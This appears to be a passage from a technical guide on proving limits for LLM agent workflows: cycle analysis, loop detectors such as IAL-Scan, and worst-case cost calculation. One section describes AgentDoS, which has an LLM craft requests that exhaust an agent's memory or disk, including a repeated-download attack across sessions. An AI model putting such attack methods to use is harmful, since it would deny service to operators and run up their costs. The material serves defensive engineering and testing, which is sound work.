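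The number of searchers is an unknown width because it depends on the planner's reply. In LangGraph, a routing function can return a list of Send objects, and the framework runs the target once for each, in parallel. Extraction can identify the target but not the length of the list. The designer should treat the width as unlimited until code enforces a maximum, for example by keeping only the first 20 sub-questions. The code could instead reject a longer list and prompt the planner for a shorter one, but that adds a cycle, which needs its own limit. The designer should treat the number of searches one reply can request as unlimited too, until code caps it.

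Tools may also be unknown before the run. An agent can request a list of tools from an MCP server when it starts, and the server's owner can change that list at any time. Wang and colleagues examined 100 agents for which AgentFlow had reported no risk and found nine risks it had missed, partly because some tools were attached at run time. A designer can represent these tools as a single node with edges to and from the agent. A cap on the agent's turns limits that cycle but not what happens inside each call, because an unknown tool might retry endlessly or start agents of its own. The designer should assume the tool's consumption is unlimited until the operator restricts the agent to known tools or enforces a limit on the tool itself. A timeout in the agent's code may not be enough, since the server can keep working after the agent stops waiting.

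If an agent has a tool for starting other agents, the graph needs an edge from it to every kind of agent it can start. If the searchers could start searchers, the graph would have an edge from the searcher to itself, and both width and depth would be unlimited. The simplest way to limit depth is to withhold the tool from agents that another agent has started. If the model can also write a new agent's instructions and choose its tools, one node can represent all such agents, as long as it has every tool that any of them could receive.

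When a model generates the workflow, there is no graph to extract before the run. The designer has to assume that any permitted step can follow any other, including itself, and that any step can start an unlimited number of others. That graph gives no useful bound, so the designer has to limit the run as a whole. Alternatively, the program can extract and check the graph of each generated workflow before executing it. Xavier and colleagues suggest repeating the checks whenever a workflow changes during a run, and both analysers are fast enough for this. But the program would also have to reject any cycle or fan-out that has no enforced limit, and neither analyser is designed to do that.

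These assumptions can make a modest workflow look unbounded. If the result is too pessimistic, the designer should restrict the code, for example by listing a route's destinations and enforcing that list. Deleting an edge because it seems unlikely to be followed would make any bound calculated from the graph unreliable.

### Comparing the graph with recorded runs

A static check is only as reliable as the graph it examines. Xavier and colleagues prove that if Agentproof finds no violation of an ordering policy, no path through the extracted graph violates that policy, but the proof doesn't cover edges that the extractor missed. Wang and colleagues warn that AgentFlow is less effective on structures that developers build themselves, and that its rules need updating as frameworks change.

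Recorded runs can expose missing edges. Splunk's callbacks for LangGraph, for example, handle both Command and Send without extra configuration. The designer needs to record every model call, tool call and agent start, and the event that caused each one. Ordering the events by time isn't enough, because events from parallel searchers interleave and would appear to trigger one another. From this record, a script can match each event to a node and each cause to an edge. *GRADE* (2026), which compares graph representations of agents, mentions that the anomaly detection system SentinelAgent similarly pairs a declared graph with an observed one.

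If a recorded step matches no edge, either the graph is incomplete or the program did something its designer didn't intend. The designer has to find the cause before calculating a bound.

The counts should also match the records of the services the agent called, since the agent's log may omit a client library's retries. If four searchers take five turns each and request one search on every turn except the last, the agent's log should show 16 searches. If the search service received 19 requests, the other three probably came from retries or code the extraction missed.

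Ordinary runs may never take the rarer routes, so some test runs should force them by using a substitute reviewer that always rejects the work and a substitute search service that always fails. An edge that still doesn't appear in any recording should stay in the graph unless the code rules it out.

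## Finding cycles that no limit covers

Almost every agent that uses tools has a cycle in its execution graph, and a cycle is a fault only when nothing guarantees that a run will leave it. Once a designer has extracted the graph, standard algorithms can quickly find every place where a run could repeat. Deciding whether a limit covers each of these places is harder, because a limit can be placed beside a cycle, or even inside it, without stopping it.

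### Grouping the nodes that can repeat

Listing every cycle soon becomes impractical. If ten agents can all hand work to one another, their graph contains 1,112,073 cycles. A designer can instead look for strongly connected components, the largest possible sets of nodes that can all reach one another, and the ten agents form only one of these.

Every cycle lies within one component, because each node on a cycle can reach all the others by following the cycle. Tarjan and Zwick (2022), in *Finding Strong Components Using Depth-First Search*, also prove that any path between two nodes in a component stays inside it. A path that leaves a component therefore can't return to it, so only edges inside components can repeat.

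To find the planner's component in the research assistant, the designer can trace the edges forwards and then backwards from the planner. The planner can reach the searcher, the search tool, the reviewer and the end. The start, the searcher, the search tool and the reviewer can reach the planner. The searcher, the search tool and the reviewer appear on both lists, so they form a component with the planner. The start and the end are each a separate component. *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms* (Tarjan, 1972) gives a method that finds all the components of a graph in time proportional to its size, so even a large workflow takes little computing.

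A component with only one node needs an extra check for an edge from the node to itself, because such an edge doesn't change the list of components. A typical example is a tool that retries its own failed requests.

### Three questions about each component

For each component that contains a cycle, the designer needs to know whether the cycle reaches a costly call or state that grows, what determines whether the cycle continues, and whether an effective bound covers the whole repeated path.

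Costly calls include calls to models, paid tools and other agents. Growing state, such as a message history, can fill memory even if the loop makes no costly calls. A loop that only reads the lines of a short file makes no costly calls and doesn't accumulate state, so the designer can usually ignore it.

Hou and colleagues classify loops by what decides whether they continue: a deterministic rule, the model's output, a tool's result, the state of an outside system, an error or a mixture of these. In the research assistant, models control the cycle through the reviewer and the one between the searcher and its tool, while the search service's responses control the retries. All three cycles have an exit, but nothing guarantees that the models or the search service's responses will trigger it.

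Checking whether a loop has a limit is easier than predicting whether it will end without one. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) points out that program termination is undecidable, which means no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will end. But if a counter ends the loop regardless, the designer doesn't need to predict what the reviewer's model will do.

To check a component, the designer can delete each edge that a limit prevents a run from following indefinitely, then compute the components again. Any cycle that remains is not covered by a limit. Suppose the code allows the reviewer two rejections. Deleting the edge from the reviewer to the planner leaves a smaller component containing the searcher and the search tool. Each searcher is capped at 15 turns, so the designer can also delete the edge from the tool back to the searcher. The client library caps attempts at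 four, so the designer can delete the tool's edge to itself. No cycles remain, so no path can continue forever.

The order of deletion matters because some counters reset. Each searcher's turn count resets on every pass, which is safe because the limit on rejections already caps the number of passes. If the rejection count also reset whenever the planner wrote a new plan, it would never reach two, and the designer couldn't delete the edge. A counter can safely reset only at a step that another limit already prevents from recurring forever.

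This method also assumes that each call ends. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026), a formal language for describing agents, includes a machine-checked proof that a loop with a limit of n stops after at most n rounds, provided every model and tool call inside it finishes. A search client that retries forever violates this condition, so the searcher's 15-turn cap can't end a run stuck in its first search.

### Why a limit on an inner agent isn't enough

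Suppose the research assistant caps each searcher at 15 turns but doesn't limit the reviewer. One pass with four searchers takes at most 62 model calls. If the reviewer rejects the work 99 times, the run can take 6,200 calls without any searcher exceeding its cap, because each pass starts new searchers with new counters. Hou and colleagues likewise say that capping the turns of an agent inside an evaluation loop doesn't limit the outer loop unless the cap also controls the path back to the start of that loop.

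| Limit in the research assistant | Covers the cycle through the reviewer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 turns per searcher | No | Every pass starts new searchers |
| 20 searchers per plan | No | It restricts the width of a pass, not the number of passes |
| An instruction to accept the third version | No | The reviewer's model may not follow it |
| Two rejections, with a count that each new plan resets | No | The count never reaches two |
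| Two rejections, with a count kept for the whole run | Yes | Every rejection adds to the count |
| 500 model calls for the whole run | Yes | Every pass makes model calls |

The cap of 500 calls also covers the cycle between the searcher and the search tool, because each pass through the cycle includes a call to the searcher's model. It doesn't cover the client library's retries, which involve no model calls.

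Code that handles a limit error can create another loop. If the planner stops with an error after 500 calls, and code around the workflow catches the error and restarts the workflow with a fresh count, the limit applies to each run but not to the number of restarts.

### How IAL-Scan finds an uncovered loop

IAL-Scan, a detector that Hou and colleagues published in July 2026, automates this kind of check for Python projects built with any of eight agent frameworks. They illustrate it with a loop in Bisheng, an open-source agent application. The loop sends messages to a Moonshot model and repeats as long as the response gives a tool call as the reason the model stopped. When the model requests a web search, the loop adds the request and a tool message to the history, then sends the longer history back to the model.

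IAL-Scan first translates the project into a representation that doesn't depend on the framework. It records functions and agents, the loops and routers that control repetition, calls to models and tools, changes to stored state, limits, and exits. For Bisheng, it records the loop and its condition, a costly model call, a growing message history, and an exit that depends on the model's output, but it finds no limit.

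Rules for each framework add the connections that appear only at run time, such as those to registered tools. They also attach each limit, such as a maximum number of turns, to the part of the program it restricts.

IAL-Scan builds a dependence graph from these records. Its nodes represent loops and other controllers, costly calls, growing state, and the functions or workflows that contain them. Its edges show how control passes between them. In the Bisheng graph, edges run from the function to the loop, and from the loop to the model call and the history update. A feedback edge closes the cycle, and another edge leads to the exit.

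The analyser then finds the strongly connected components, ignoring exit edges because they show how repetition might stop. It keeps only cycles that an agent's entry point can reach and that involve agent activity, costly calls or growing state. It also discards common harmless loops, such as those that read a data stream or fetch a list page by page.

For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether the cycle continues and looks for a limit on that controller, the surrounding function or workflow, or the feedback path. It labels a missing, weak, disabled, ineffective or bypassed limit as inadequate. It accepts framework defaults, limits that depend on configuration, and limits that it can verify in the code. Accepting defaults and configuration-dependent limits is reasonable for a survey of other people's projects, but designers checking their own workflow should look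 up the actual value, because a new framework version or a deployment setting can change it.

Finally, an LLM (GPT-5.5 in the main experiment) reviews doubtful cases using a short excerpt of the relevant code. It can only propose discarding a finding, for example because the loop has a firm limit or appears only in tests. IAL-Scan accepts the proposal only if the excerpt supports it and the static analysis doesn't contradict it.

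Bisheng's loop also mishandles requests for tools other than web search. When it reaches such a request, a break statement ends the inner loop that processes the requests, but the outer loop continues. If that was the only request, the function calls the model again with the same messages, and the model will probably make the same request.

A limit elsewhere in the agent might not help, because the function is part of a wrapper that the rest of the program treats as a model. If the agent were capped at 15 turns, each use of the wrapper would count as one turn, however many model calls it made. Designers should therefore put the cap inside the loop or count model calls where the program sends them to the provider.

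### What IAL-Scan found in 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues collected 6,549 Python repositories with at least one star from GitHub. They excluded frameworks, tutorials and isolated examples. The static analysis found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects, and the LLM filter reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Precision, the share of reports that were correct, was 91.9%.

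| Failure pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through nested runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

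LangGraph accounted for 23 of the failures and AutoGen for 22. These counts don't show that the two frameworks are riskier than the others, because the paper doesn't give the number of projects that used each one.

In LiteRAG, one of the projects with an unlimited retry, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the program can parse it. The code catches each parsing error without recording or counting it, so the loop continues for as long as the model uses the wrong format. The program also repeats the call when a plan is rejected.

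All six false alarms involved real loops with limits that were hard to find. Two workflows kept their step or fallback counters outside the loop body, and another project relied on its framework's default of three iterations. The remaining limits were a cap of two tool calls, a retry budget combined with timeouts, and a maximum of two conversation turns.

Liu had a similar problem when checking 835 agent configurations from GitHub. The checker classified 94.1% as structurally incomplete, but when it read only the configuration files, just 54% of its warnings were correct. When it also read the accompanying Python code, precision rose to between 96% and 100% on smaller samples. One configuration, for example, listed no tool for ending the task because CrewAI handled this in its own code. The 94.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many agents can run forever, and a configuration file alone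 isn't enough to show that a limit is missing.

### What each part of the analyser contributes

Hou and colleagues tested which parts of IAL-Scan matter by removing them one at a time and repeating the analysis on the 264 projects with candidates. They also ran the complete analyser three times.

| Version | Candidate loops | Reports | Of the 68 confirmed | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, main run | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
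| Complete, third run | 340 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without framework rules | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the test for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the bound check | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the LLM filter | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework rules clearly reduce false alarms, and the test for agent activity keeps the number of candidates manageable. The number of confirmed failures is weaker evidence of each part's value, because removing a component lowered it from 68 to between 60 and 62, but repeating the complete analysis also lowered it, to 64 and then 60.

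The bound check made little difference. Without it, the number of candidates rose only from 340 to 365, and the final counts matched those of the complete analyser's third run. The LLM also looks for firm limits when it reviews candidates, so it may have removed many of the candidates that the bound check would have caught. Relying on the LLM for this is a weakness for anyone who needs a guarantee, because its decisions vary. Given the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.4-mini kept 41 of the 68 confirmed failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 47 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 54.

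*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* reports that models often predict correctly whether a C program will end, but frequently fail to produce a valid description of an infinite path when asked to prove that a program never ends. They also tend to do worse on longer and more complex code. IAL-Scan's short excerpts probably reduce the problem with long code, but its filter can still discard a real failure by mistake.

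Designers checking a single workflow can avoid the risk by reading every candidate themselves. The static stage produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, or about 1.3 per project, and took an average of 3.8 seconds for each. The LLM filter saves much more work in a survey of thousands of repositories than it would for a team with one agent.

The researchers also gave the 264 projects to two simpler detectors based on GPT-5.5. A coding agent that could explore each repository found 50 of the 68 failures and produced 140 alerts. Prompting the model directly with one file at a time found 23 and produced 183 alerts.

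This comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 failures come from its own reports, so no other method could exceed that number. The alternatives were also tightly constrained. The coding agent hit its three-minute limit or an error in 75 projects, and the direct prompt included only 12,958 of 34,634 Python files, many of them truncated. Even so, IAL-Scan used about 4,200 tokens per project, compared with 141,900 for the coding agent.

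### What the 68 failures leave unknown

Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, so a detector that reported one obvious failure and missed a thousand others would have a precision of 100%. To measure recall, the share of failures that a detector finds, researchers need a set of projects in which every failure is known, and no such set exists for agent loops.

The search for missed failures was limited. Hou and colleagues examined 239 places that only the two simpler detectors had flagged and found seven more failures. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of 75 known failures, or 91%, but its recall could be lower because all three detectors may have missed some of the same failures. The comparison also excluded the other 6,285 projects, in which IAL-Scan had no candidates.

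The LLM filter may also have discarded real failures. The 272 false alarms counted without the filter include 266 candidates that the filter removed in the main run, and the paper doesn't describe a manual review of these. In the third run, the filter removed eight failures that the researchers had already confirmed, so the main run could have lost some too. The 47 affected projects, 0.7% of the collection, are therefore best read as a minimum.

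The researchers confirmed each failure by reading the code and agreeing that a path could repeat, that whether it continued depended on events at run time, and that no strong limit covered it. They didn't report running the projects until a loop got out of control, and the impacts they list, such as API costs in 65 of the 68 cases, are consequences they expected.

Some of these loops may rarely repeat. In an assistant from NVIDIA's collection of example applications, the program prompts the model to "Respond with a real output" if a reply contains neither text nor a tool request. The loop has no limit, but it repeats only while the model keeps returning empty replies. An operator might see this once in thousands of requests, or constantly after a faulty model update. The flaw is still worth correcting because a retry cap takes little work to add, but finding the flaw doesn't show how much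 money the loop has wasted.

### Testing whether a running agent fails

AgentDoS provides stronger evidence about individual failures, but Luo, Dai and colleagues designed it for a different problem, finding ways to exhaust an agent's memory or disk space. As they describe in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, it combines static analysis with fuzzing, or running a program repeatedly with varied inputs until something breaks.

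AgentDoS first locates operations that store data, such as adding an item to a list or writing a file. It then determines whether the data lasts for one reply, until the chat session ends, or until an operator removes it. The static analysis discards operations that users can't influence or that have a clear size limit.

For each remaining operation, an LLM writes a request meant to trigger it. AgentDoS sends the request to the running agent and measures how close the run came to the operation and how much memory or disk space it used. The LLM then revises the most promising requests. If the data lasts only for a session, AgentDoS keeps sending requests in that session; otherwise, it starts a new session each time. It reports a vulnerability only if the agent stops responding while executing the operation.

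In one of the vulnerabilities, the limits did not cover a path that leaves the program. The agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which capped each file at about 300 MB, and it limited the number of messages per session. But the files stayed on the disk after the session ended, so an attacker could open new sessions and keep downloading. About 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk. The agent's execution graph contains no cycle through these sessions because the attacker closes the loop by sending another request.

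Luo and colleagues found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities have received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security flaws. They ran the agents on GPT-4.1 and gave each one only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if its documentation didn't say. A larger server might survive some of these attacks for longer.

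The researchers report a recall of 94.7%, which is probably too high. It is based on 38 vulnerabilities, the 36 that AgentDoS found and two that it missed. They found those two by checking 103 of the operations that AgentDoS had not flagged, a sample of 5%. If the rest contain vulnerabilities at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 40 in total, and its recall is closer to 50%, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

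AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that looks for other kinds of security flaw, found only three of the 38 vulnerabilities. Most of AgentDoS's advantage came from revising its requests, since it found only 16 without revising them.

| | IAL-Scan | AgentDoS |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Costly cycles without an effective limit | Ways to exhaust memory or disk space |
| Tested on | 6,549 projects | 20 agents |
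| Found | 68 failures in 47 projects | 36 vulnerabilities in 16 agents |
| Evidence for each finding | Reviewers agreed after reading the code | The running agent stopped responding |
| Average effort | 31 seconds and 4,200 tokens per project | Six hours and 9.3 million tokens per agent |

The two detectors can give different results for the same project and both be correct. The loop that Hou and colleagues describe is in Bisheng, an application in which AgentDoS found no vulnerabilities. That loop mainly uses model calls and tokens, which AgentDoS doesn't measure. A team that pays for model calls and also runs its own servers needs to check for both kinds of failure.

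After Luo and colleagues reported the problem in AutoGPT, its developers limited each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and had the program delete the directory after each task. The directory limit bounds the total size of repeated downloads within one task, and deleting the directory keeps files from accumulating across tasks. An attacker who could run many tasks at once might still fill the disk.

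### What cycle analysis can't find

A workflow with no cycles can still consume far too much. If each searcher made one search and the reviewer always accepted the result, the only cycles in the research assistant's graph would be the client library's retries, but the planner could still start 4,000 searchers at once. Cycle analysis would not detect this, because each path is short and only the number of parallel paths is large. The designer has to check the width of every fan-out separately.

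Width also matters inside a cycle that has a limit. Liu's proof assumes that each round of a loop starts at most one further round. If an agent can start two copies of itself, and a limit allows 20 levels including the first agent, a run can contain 1,048,575 agents. The limit guarantees that the run will end, but the operator would probably run out of money first. Similarly, a cap of 10,000 passes would cover the reviewer's cycle but allow more passes than any operator would want to pay for.

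Some cycles pass through systems outside the code. For example, an agent might post a comment in an issue tracker that starts the agent again after every new comment. An analyser that examines only the agent's code won't detect this cycle, because each run ends normally. Designers can add the missing edge by hand if they know how the tracker is configured.

Static analysis also can't tell that a loop is making no progress when only the meaning of its results shows it, and Hou and colleagues exclude such loops from IAL-Scan's scope. Two runs of the research assistant can follow the same path through the graph even if one finds a new source on every pass and the other only rewords what it already has. A limit on passes stops both at the same point. To stop the unproductive run sooner, the program has to compare each pass's results with earlier ones while the agent is running.

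## Calculating the worst case a workflow can reach

A limit on every cycle guarantees that a run will end, but the run may still use a lot of resources. Hou and colleagues' detector checks whether limits exist but doesn't calculate the total usage they allow. The designer calculates that total by multiplying and adding the limits through the execution graph. With modest limits, the research assistant can make at most 252 model calls and 240 tool calls, and read just under two million input tokens.

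### Why a bound is provable when termination in general is not

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will end. Turing (1936) proved the original version of this result, for abstract computing machines, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The modern proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could correctly predict for any program whether it will end. A second program could run the checker on its own code and do the opposite, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will end and stopping if the checker predicts that it will loop. Either prediction would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

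Developers can write an agent's code in any ordinary programming language, so the result applies to agents too. But it rules out only a method that works for every program, so proofs about particular programs are still possible. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* mentions various tools that approximate termination analysis.

The standard way to prove that a loop ends is to find a quantity that decreases on every lap and can't decrease forever, such as a whole number that never goes below zero. A formula that assigns this quantity to each state of the program is called a ranking function. Manna and Waldinger explain that an infinite run would make the quantity decrease forever, which is impossible. They credit the method to Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), which set out a basis for proofs about programs, including proofs that they end. Turing had already used a decreasing quantity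 in June 1949 to show that a routine for calculating factorials would end, as Wiedijk explains in *A large routine*. In *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), Apt and Olderog treat both men as precursors of Hoare's logic, a formal system for proving programs correct.

A counter of remaining passes is a simple ranking function. If the research assistant sets the counter to three, the loop ends after at most three passes, whatever the reviewer's model outputs. To prove this, it is enough to show that the code lowers the counter on every pass, never raises it, and stops the loop at zero.

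*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) contains a proof of this kind for an agent that repeatedly drafts and criticises its own work. The loop halts within a set number of rounds, even if an adversary writes the drafts, because the code counts rounds and stops unconditionally at the maximum. The paper also tests whether successive drafts become more alike, but presents this only as a conjecture, so a designer can't rely on it for a bound.

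Nested loops complicate the proof slightly because the searchers' turn counters restart on every pass. The designer can rank states in dictionary order, first by the passes left and then by the turns left in the current pass. Moving from three passes and no turns left to two passes and eight turns left is then a decrease.

A proof that every run will end doesn't always give a limit on the number of calls. Suppose the planner's model chose how many turns the searchers could take on each pass, with no maximum. The ranking would still decrease at every step, so every run would end, but no limit on calls predicted in advance would hold for all runs. A worst-case bound requires every counter to start from a value whose maximum is fixed before the run.

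### From single calls to the whole run

Engineers of real-time systems face a similar problem. Software that controls a car engine has to respond by a deadline, so they calculate an upper bound on its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on particular hardware. They typically bound the time for each short stretch of code, apply the limits on loop iterations and find the slowest path. The bound may be higher than the true worst case but must never be lower, so they can't rely on the longest time measured in testing, which may have missed the slowest path.

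An agent's designer can do the same with calls, tokens or dollars instead of processor time. Shanghooshabad (2026), in *FAOPs*, gives rules for combining time and cost limits across an agent workflow. In practice, the designer can apply them in this order:

1. Find the most that each model or tool call can consume.
2. Multiply by the number of attempts allowed.
3. Multiply the contents of each loop by its maximum number of laps, starting with the innermost loop.
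4. Multiply the cost of a fan-out by its width. For time, take the slowest branch.
5. Add the steps that run one after another.
6. Where a router chooses one of several paths, take the dearest.
7. Add anything that runs after a failure, a timeout or an exhausted loop.

The most expensive path gives the correct worst case only if the program runs just one path. If it starts two searches at the same time and keeps whichever result arrives first, the operator may pay for both, so the worst case includes both costs.

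Shanghooshabad calculates the maximum time and the maximum cost separately. If one path costs $5 and takes ten seconds, and another costs $1 and takes a minute, the bound is $5 and one minute, although no run can reach both. The method requires that no workflow call itself, even indirectly, because each workflow's bound depends on the bounds of those it calls. A designer can rewrite a self-calling workflow as a loop with a limit.

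Liu gives a shorter rule for a single loop, which is to multiply the number of steps by the cost of the most expensive call. In Liu's example, 20 steps at $0.01 per model call cost at most $0.20. This assumes one call per step, but Liu describes a step as including both a model call and a tool call. If each tool call also cost $0.01, the run could cost $0.40. The designer therefore has to add up the cost of all the calls in a step before multiplying by the number of steps.

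Shanghooshabad proves that a run either finishes or reports failure within the calculated bound, provided the program and the services it calls enforce the limits. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete its task.

### The research assistant with every limit in place

Suppose the research assistant's code allows five searchers per plan, eight turns per searcher, two tool calls per turn, three passes from planner to reviewer, and two attempts per model call. The search client doesn't retry.

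Five searchers with eight turns each make 40 model calls. The planner and the reviewer add one each, so a pass takes 42. With three passes and two attempts per call, the bound is (1 + 40 + 1) × 3 × 2 = 252 model calls.

The bound on tool calls is 5 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 240. Retrying a model call doesn't double this figure, because the program runs the tools only after an attempt succeeds. If the code instead restarted the whole searcher after a failure, the searches could double too. If the search client made up to four attempts per search, the 240 calls could send the service 960 requests.

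The designer also has to decide what happens if the reviewer rejects the third version. Returning the findings with a standard warning adds no model calls. Having a model write an explanation adds one call that can be attempted twice, which raises the bound to 254.

Multiplying the number of calls by the size of the context window gives a crude upper bound on input tokens. With a 200,000-token window, 252 calls can use at most 50.4 million input tokens, but most prompts in this workflow are far shorter than the window.

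Limits on what the code puts into each prompt give a tighter bound. Suppose each searcher starts with 2,000 fixed tokens, and the code trims replies and search results so that each turn adds at most 1,500. The quadratic formula for an agent's growing context then gives at most 58,000 input tokens per searcher over eight turns. Suppose the code also limits each planner or reviewer prompt to 20,000 tokens.

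| Part of the run | Calculation | Most input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One searcher | 8 × 2,000 + 28 × 1,500 | 58,000 |
| Five searchers | 5 × 58,000 | 290,000 |
| One pass | 290,000 + 2 × 20,000 | 330,000 |
| Three passes | 3 × 330,000 | 990,000 |
| Two attempts per model call | 2 × 990,000 | 1,980,000 |

The result, 1.98 million, is about one twenty-fifth of the crude bound. Liu's rule would give 100,000 tokens for the searcher's model calls instead of 58,000, because it counts every turn as if it were the last and longest. All these figures are valid bounds, but the tighter ones depend on more limits working correctly. For example, if the program adds an error message to the context after each failed attempt, the message has to fit within the 1,500 tokens for that turn.

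At GPT-6 Astra's input price of $10 per million tokens, 1.98 million tokens cost $19.80. Caching usually lowers the bill, but the designer can't subtract the discount from the worst case, because the cache might expire before every call. Each call would then write its whole prompt to the cache at $12.50 per million tokens, which raises the worst case to $24.75.

Output needs its own limit. If each call is limited to 300 output tokens for searchers and 2,000 for the planner and reviewer, the run can produce at most 96,000 output tokens, which cost $4.80. These limits must include any hidden reasoning that the provider charges for. Model charges are then at most $29.55, excluding any search fees.

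### What happens when one limit is missing

Removing one limit at a time shows which totals depend on it.

| Limit removed | Model calls | Tool calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 240 | 1.98 million |
| Five searchers per plan | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Eight turns per searcher | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Two tool calls per turn | 252 | Infinite | 1.98 million |
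| Three passes | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Two attempts per model call | Infinite | 240 | Infinite |
| 1,500 tokens added per turn | 252 | 240 | 48.2 million |
| 20,000 tokens per planner or reviewer call | 252 | 240 | 4.14 million |

Without a limit on attempts, a model call that always fails can repeat forever, but it never produces a tool request, so the maximum number of searches stays at 240. Without a limit on tool calls per turn, the number of searches has no upper bound, but the input bound doesn't change as long as the code trims each turn's combined results to 1,500 tokens. An operator who watched only token use could miss this failure.

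Removing either token limit leaves a finite total because the context window still applies. Removing the searcher limit affects the total far more than removing the planner and reviewer limit, because searchers make 240 of the 252 calls.

A maximum reply length would make the number of searchers finite even without a limit on width, because the planner has to name each sub-question in its reply. If a reply can hold 16,384 tokens and each sub-question takes at least ten, the planner could start up to 1,638 searchers. The bound would then be 78,636 model calls, which is too high to be of much use for setting a budget.

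### The bounded-termination theorem

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a stricter design called Graph Harness. A planner writes out the whole task as a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to an earlier step. The program executes this graph without changing it. If the plan proves inadequate, the planner has to produce a new version.

Wei's bounded-termination theorem says that the execution of such a plan always ends within a bounded time. It assumes that:

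- the graph has a finite number of nodes and no cycles
- every node is reachable from a starting node
- every node has a finite timeout and a finite number of retries
- every wait for a person has a time limit

The proof works because an unfinished acyclic graph always contains an unfinished node whose predecessors have all finished. That node can start, or the program can mark it as failed or skipped. Its timeout and retry limit prevent it from running forever, and once finished it never starts again. The total time is at most the sum of each node's timeout multiplied by its maximum number of attempts, plus the time limits on waiting for people. Ten nodes with one-minute timeouts and two retries each would finish within 30 minutes, even if they ran one at a time.

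The published proof is only a sketch and has gaps. It counts state changes as if a node entered each state only once, but a retry sends the node back to an earlier state. Multiplying the count by the number of attempts would correct this. The design also lets a node pause for human approval, resume and pause again without using up a retry. It limits the length of each wait but not the number of waits, so the theorem also needs a limit on approvals.

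The theorem bounds time but not tokens or money, because a node could make many model calls before its timeout. To bound the cost, the designer would also need a maximum charge for each attempt.

More seriously, the theorem covers only one version of the plan. When a node fails, Graph Harness first retries it, then changes its settings, and requests a new plan only if both fail. Wei says this order prevents unbounded replanning, but sets no maximum number of plans. Each new plan can add nodes with fresh retry limits, so a run could continue forever even though every plan in it ends. A cap on the number of plan versions would prevent this, much as the limit of three passes does in the research assistant.

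Nobody has tested the theorem's practical value. Wei describes the work as a position paper and has not published an implementation. The paper outlines an experiment comparing seven designs on 50 tasks, but reports no results.

### Fixed graphs and free agent loops

A fixed graph lets the designer check a plan before anything runs and trace each action to its plan afterwards. It also makes parallel work explicit. In Wei's hypothetical software repair, an ordinary agent loop takes 11 turns, while a fixed graph takes six rounds because some steps run at the same time. That comparison assumes the planner identifies every dependency correctly.

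Wei also surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and classified 60% as agent loops. Repeated, unproductive recovery appeared in three of the four projects that used graphs and in none of the seven that used state machines. These are informal judgements on very small groups, and the survey's categories are unreliable because an appendix lists 50 projects as agent loops under a heading that gives the total as 41, and several of them also appear in other categories. If the observation about recovery is correct, it suggests that a graph doesn't prevent runaway repetition when it can change or contain cycles.

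With a fixed graph, the agent can't add a step when it discovers something unexpected, expand a step into a smaller graph, or return to an earlier decision without a new plan. Wei acknowledges that fixed graphs suit tasks with known dependencies and checkable results, and gives researching a topic and writing a survey as an example of a task they don't suit. The research assistant's task is similar to that example.

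Fixed graphs can also waste money when the planner makes a mistake. An agent in a loop may notice an error on its next turn, whereas a faulty plan can send several parallel branches in the wrong direction. Fixed graphs also take more work to build. Wei estimates 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code for a minimal version, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple loop, and expects the overhead to outweigh the savings on tasks of one to three steps.

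A workflow can contain cycles and still have a bound. One agent limited to 126 turns, with two attempts per call, can choose every step freely and still has the same bound of 252 model calls as the research assistant. But if the agent keeps a single history that starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 per turn, it can use up to 24.1 million input tokens in total, 12 times the assistant's bound.

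For an open-ended task, a reasonable compromise is to fix the overall structure and let the models make the choices within it. The research assistant's planner can ask new questions on every pass, and its searchers can change their queries after every result, but the number of searchers, turns and passes stays within fixed limits. Shanghooshabad's method supports this by allowing loops with a maximum number of iterations. It also allows a model to generate a new workflow, which must pass structural checks before it runs. Those checks don't include the separate test for time and cost limits, so the designer would also have to require that test.

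### When a true bound is too loose to use

The crude bound of 50.4 million input tokens per request would cost $504 at Astra's input price. An operator expecting 1,000 requests a day would have to be prepared to spend $504,000 a day on input. That upper limit is correct, but it is too far above any likely bill to help the operator choose a budget.

Even the closer bound combines events that rarely happen together. To reach 252 calls, every searcher must use all its turns, the reviewer must reject the first two versions, and all 126 model calls must fail once and then succeed. In a more ordinary run, five searchers might take five turns each, with no failures and one pass. This run makes 27 model calls and uses at most 165,000 input tokens, a twelfth of the token bound.

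One long wait can also dominate a bound. Shanghooshabad illustrates the method with an invented workflow for issuing bank statements. The time limits on its automated steps, including three attempts to deliver the statement, add up to about 26 seconds. But the customer has 24 hours to choose a delivery method, so the bound for the whole run is slightly over 24 hours. The designer needs a separate bound for the automated steps to tell whether the system is slow.

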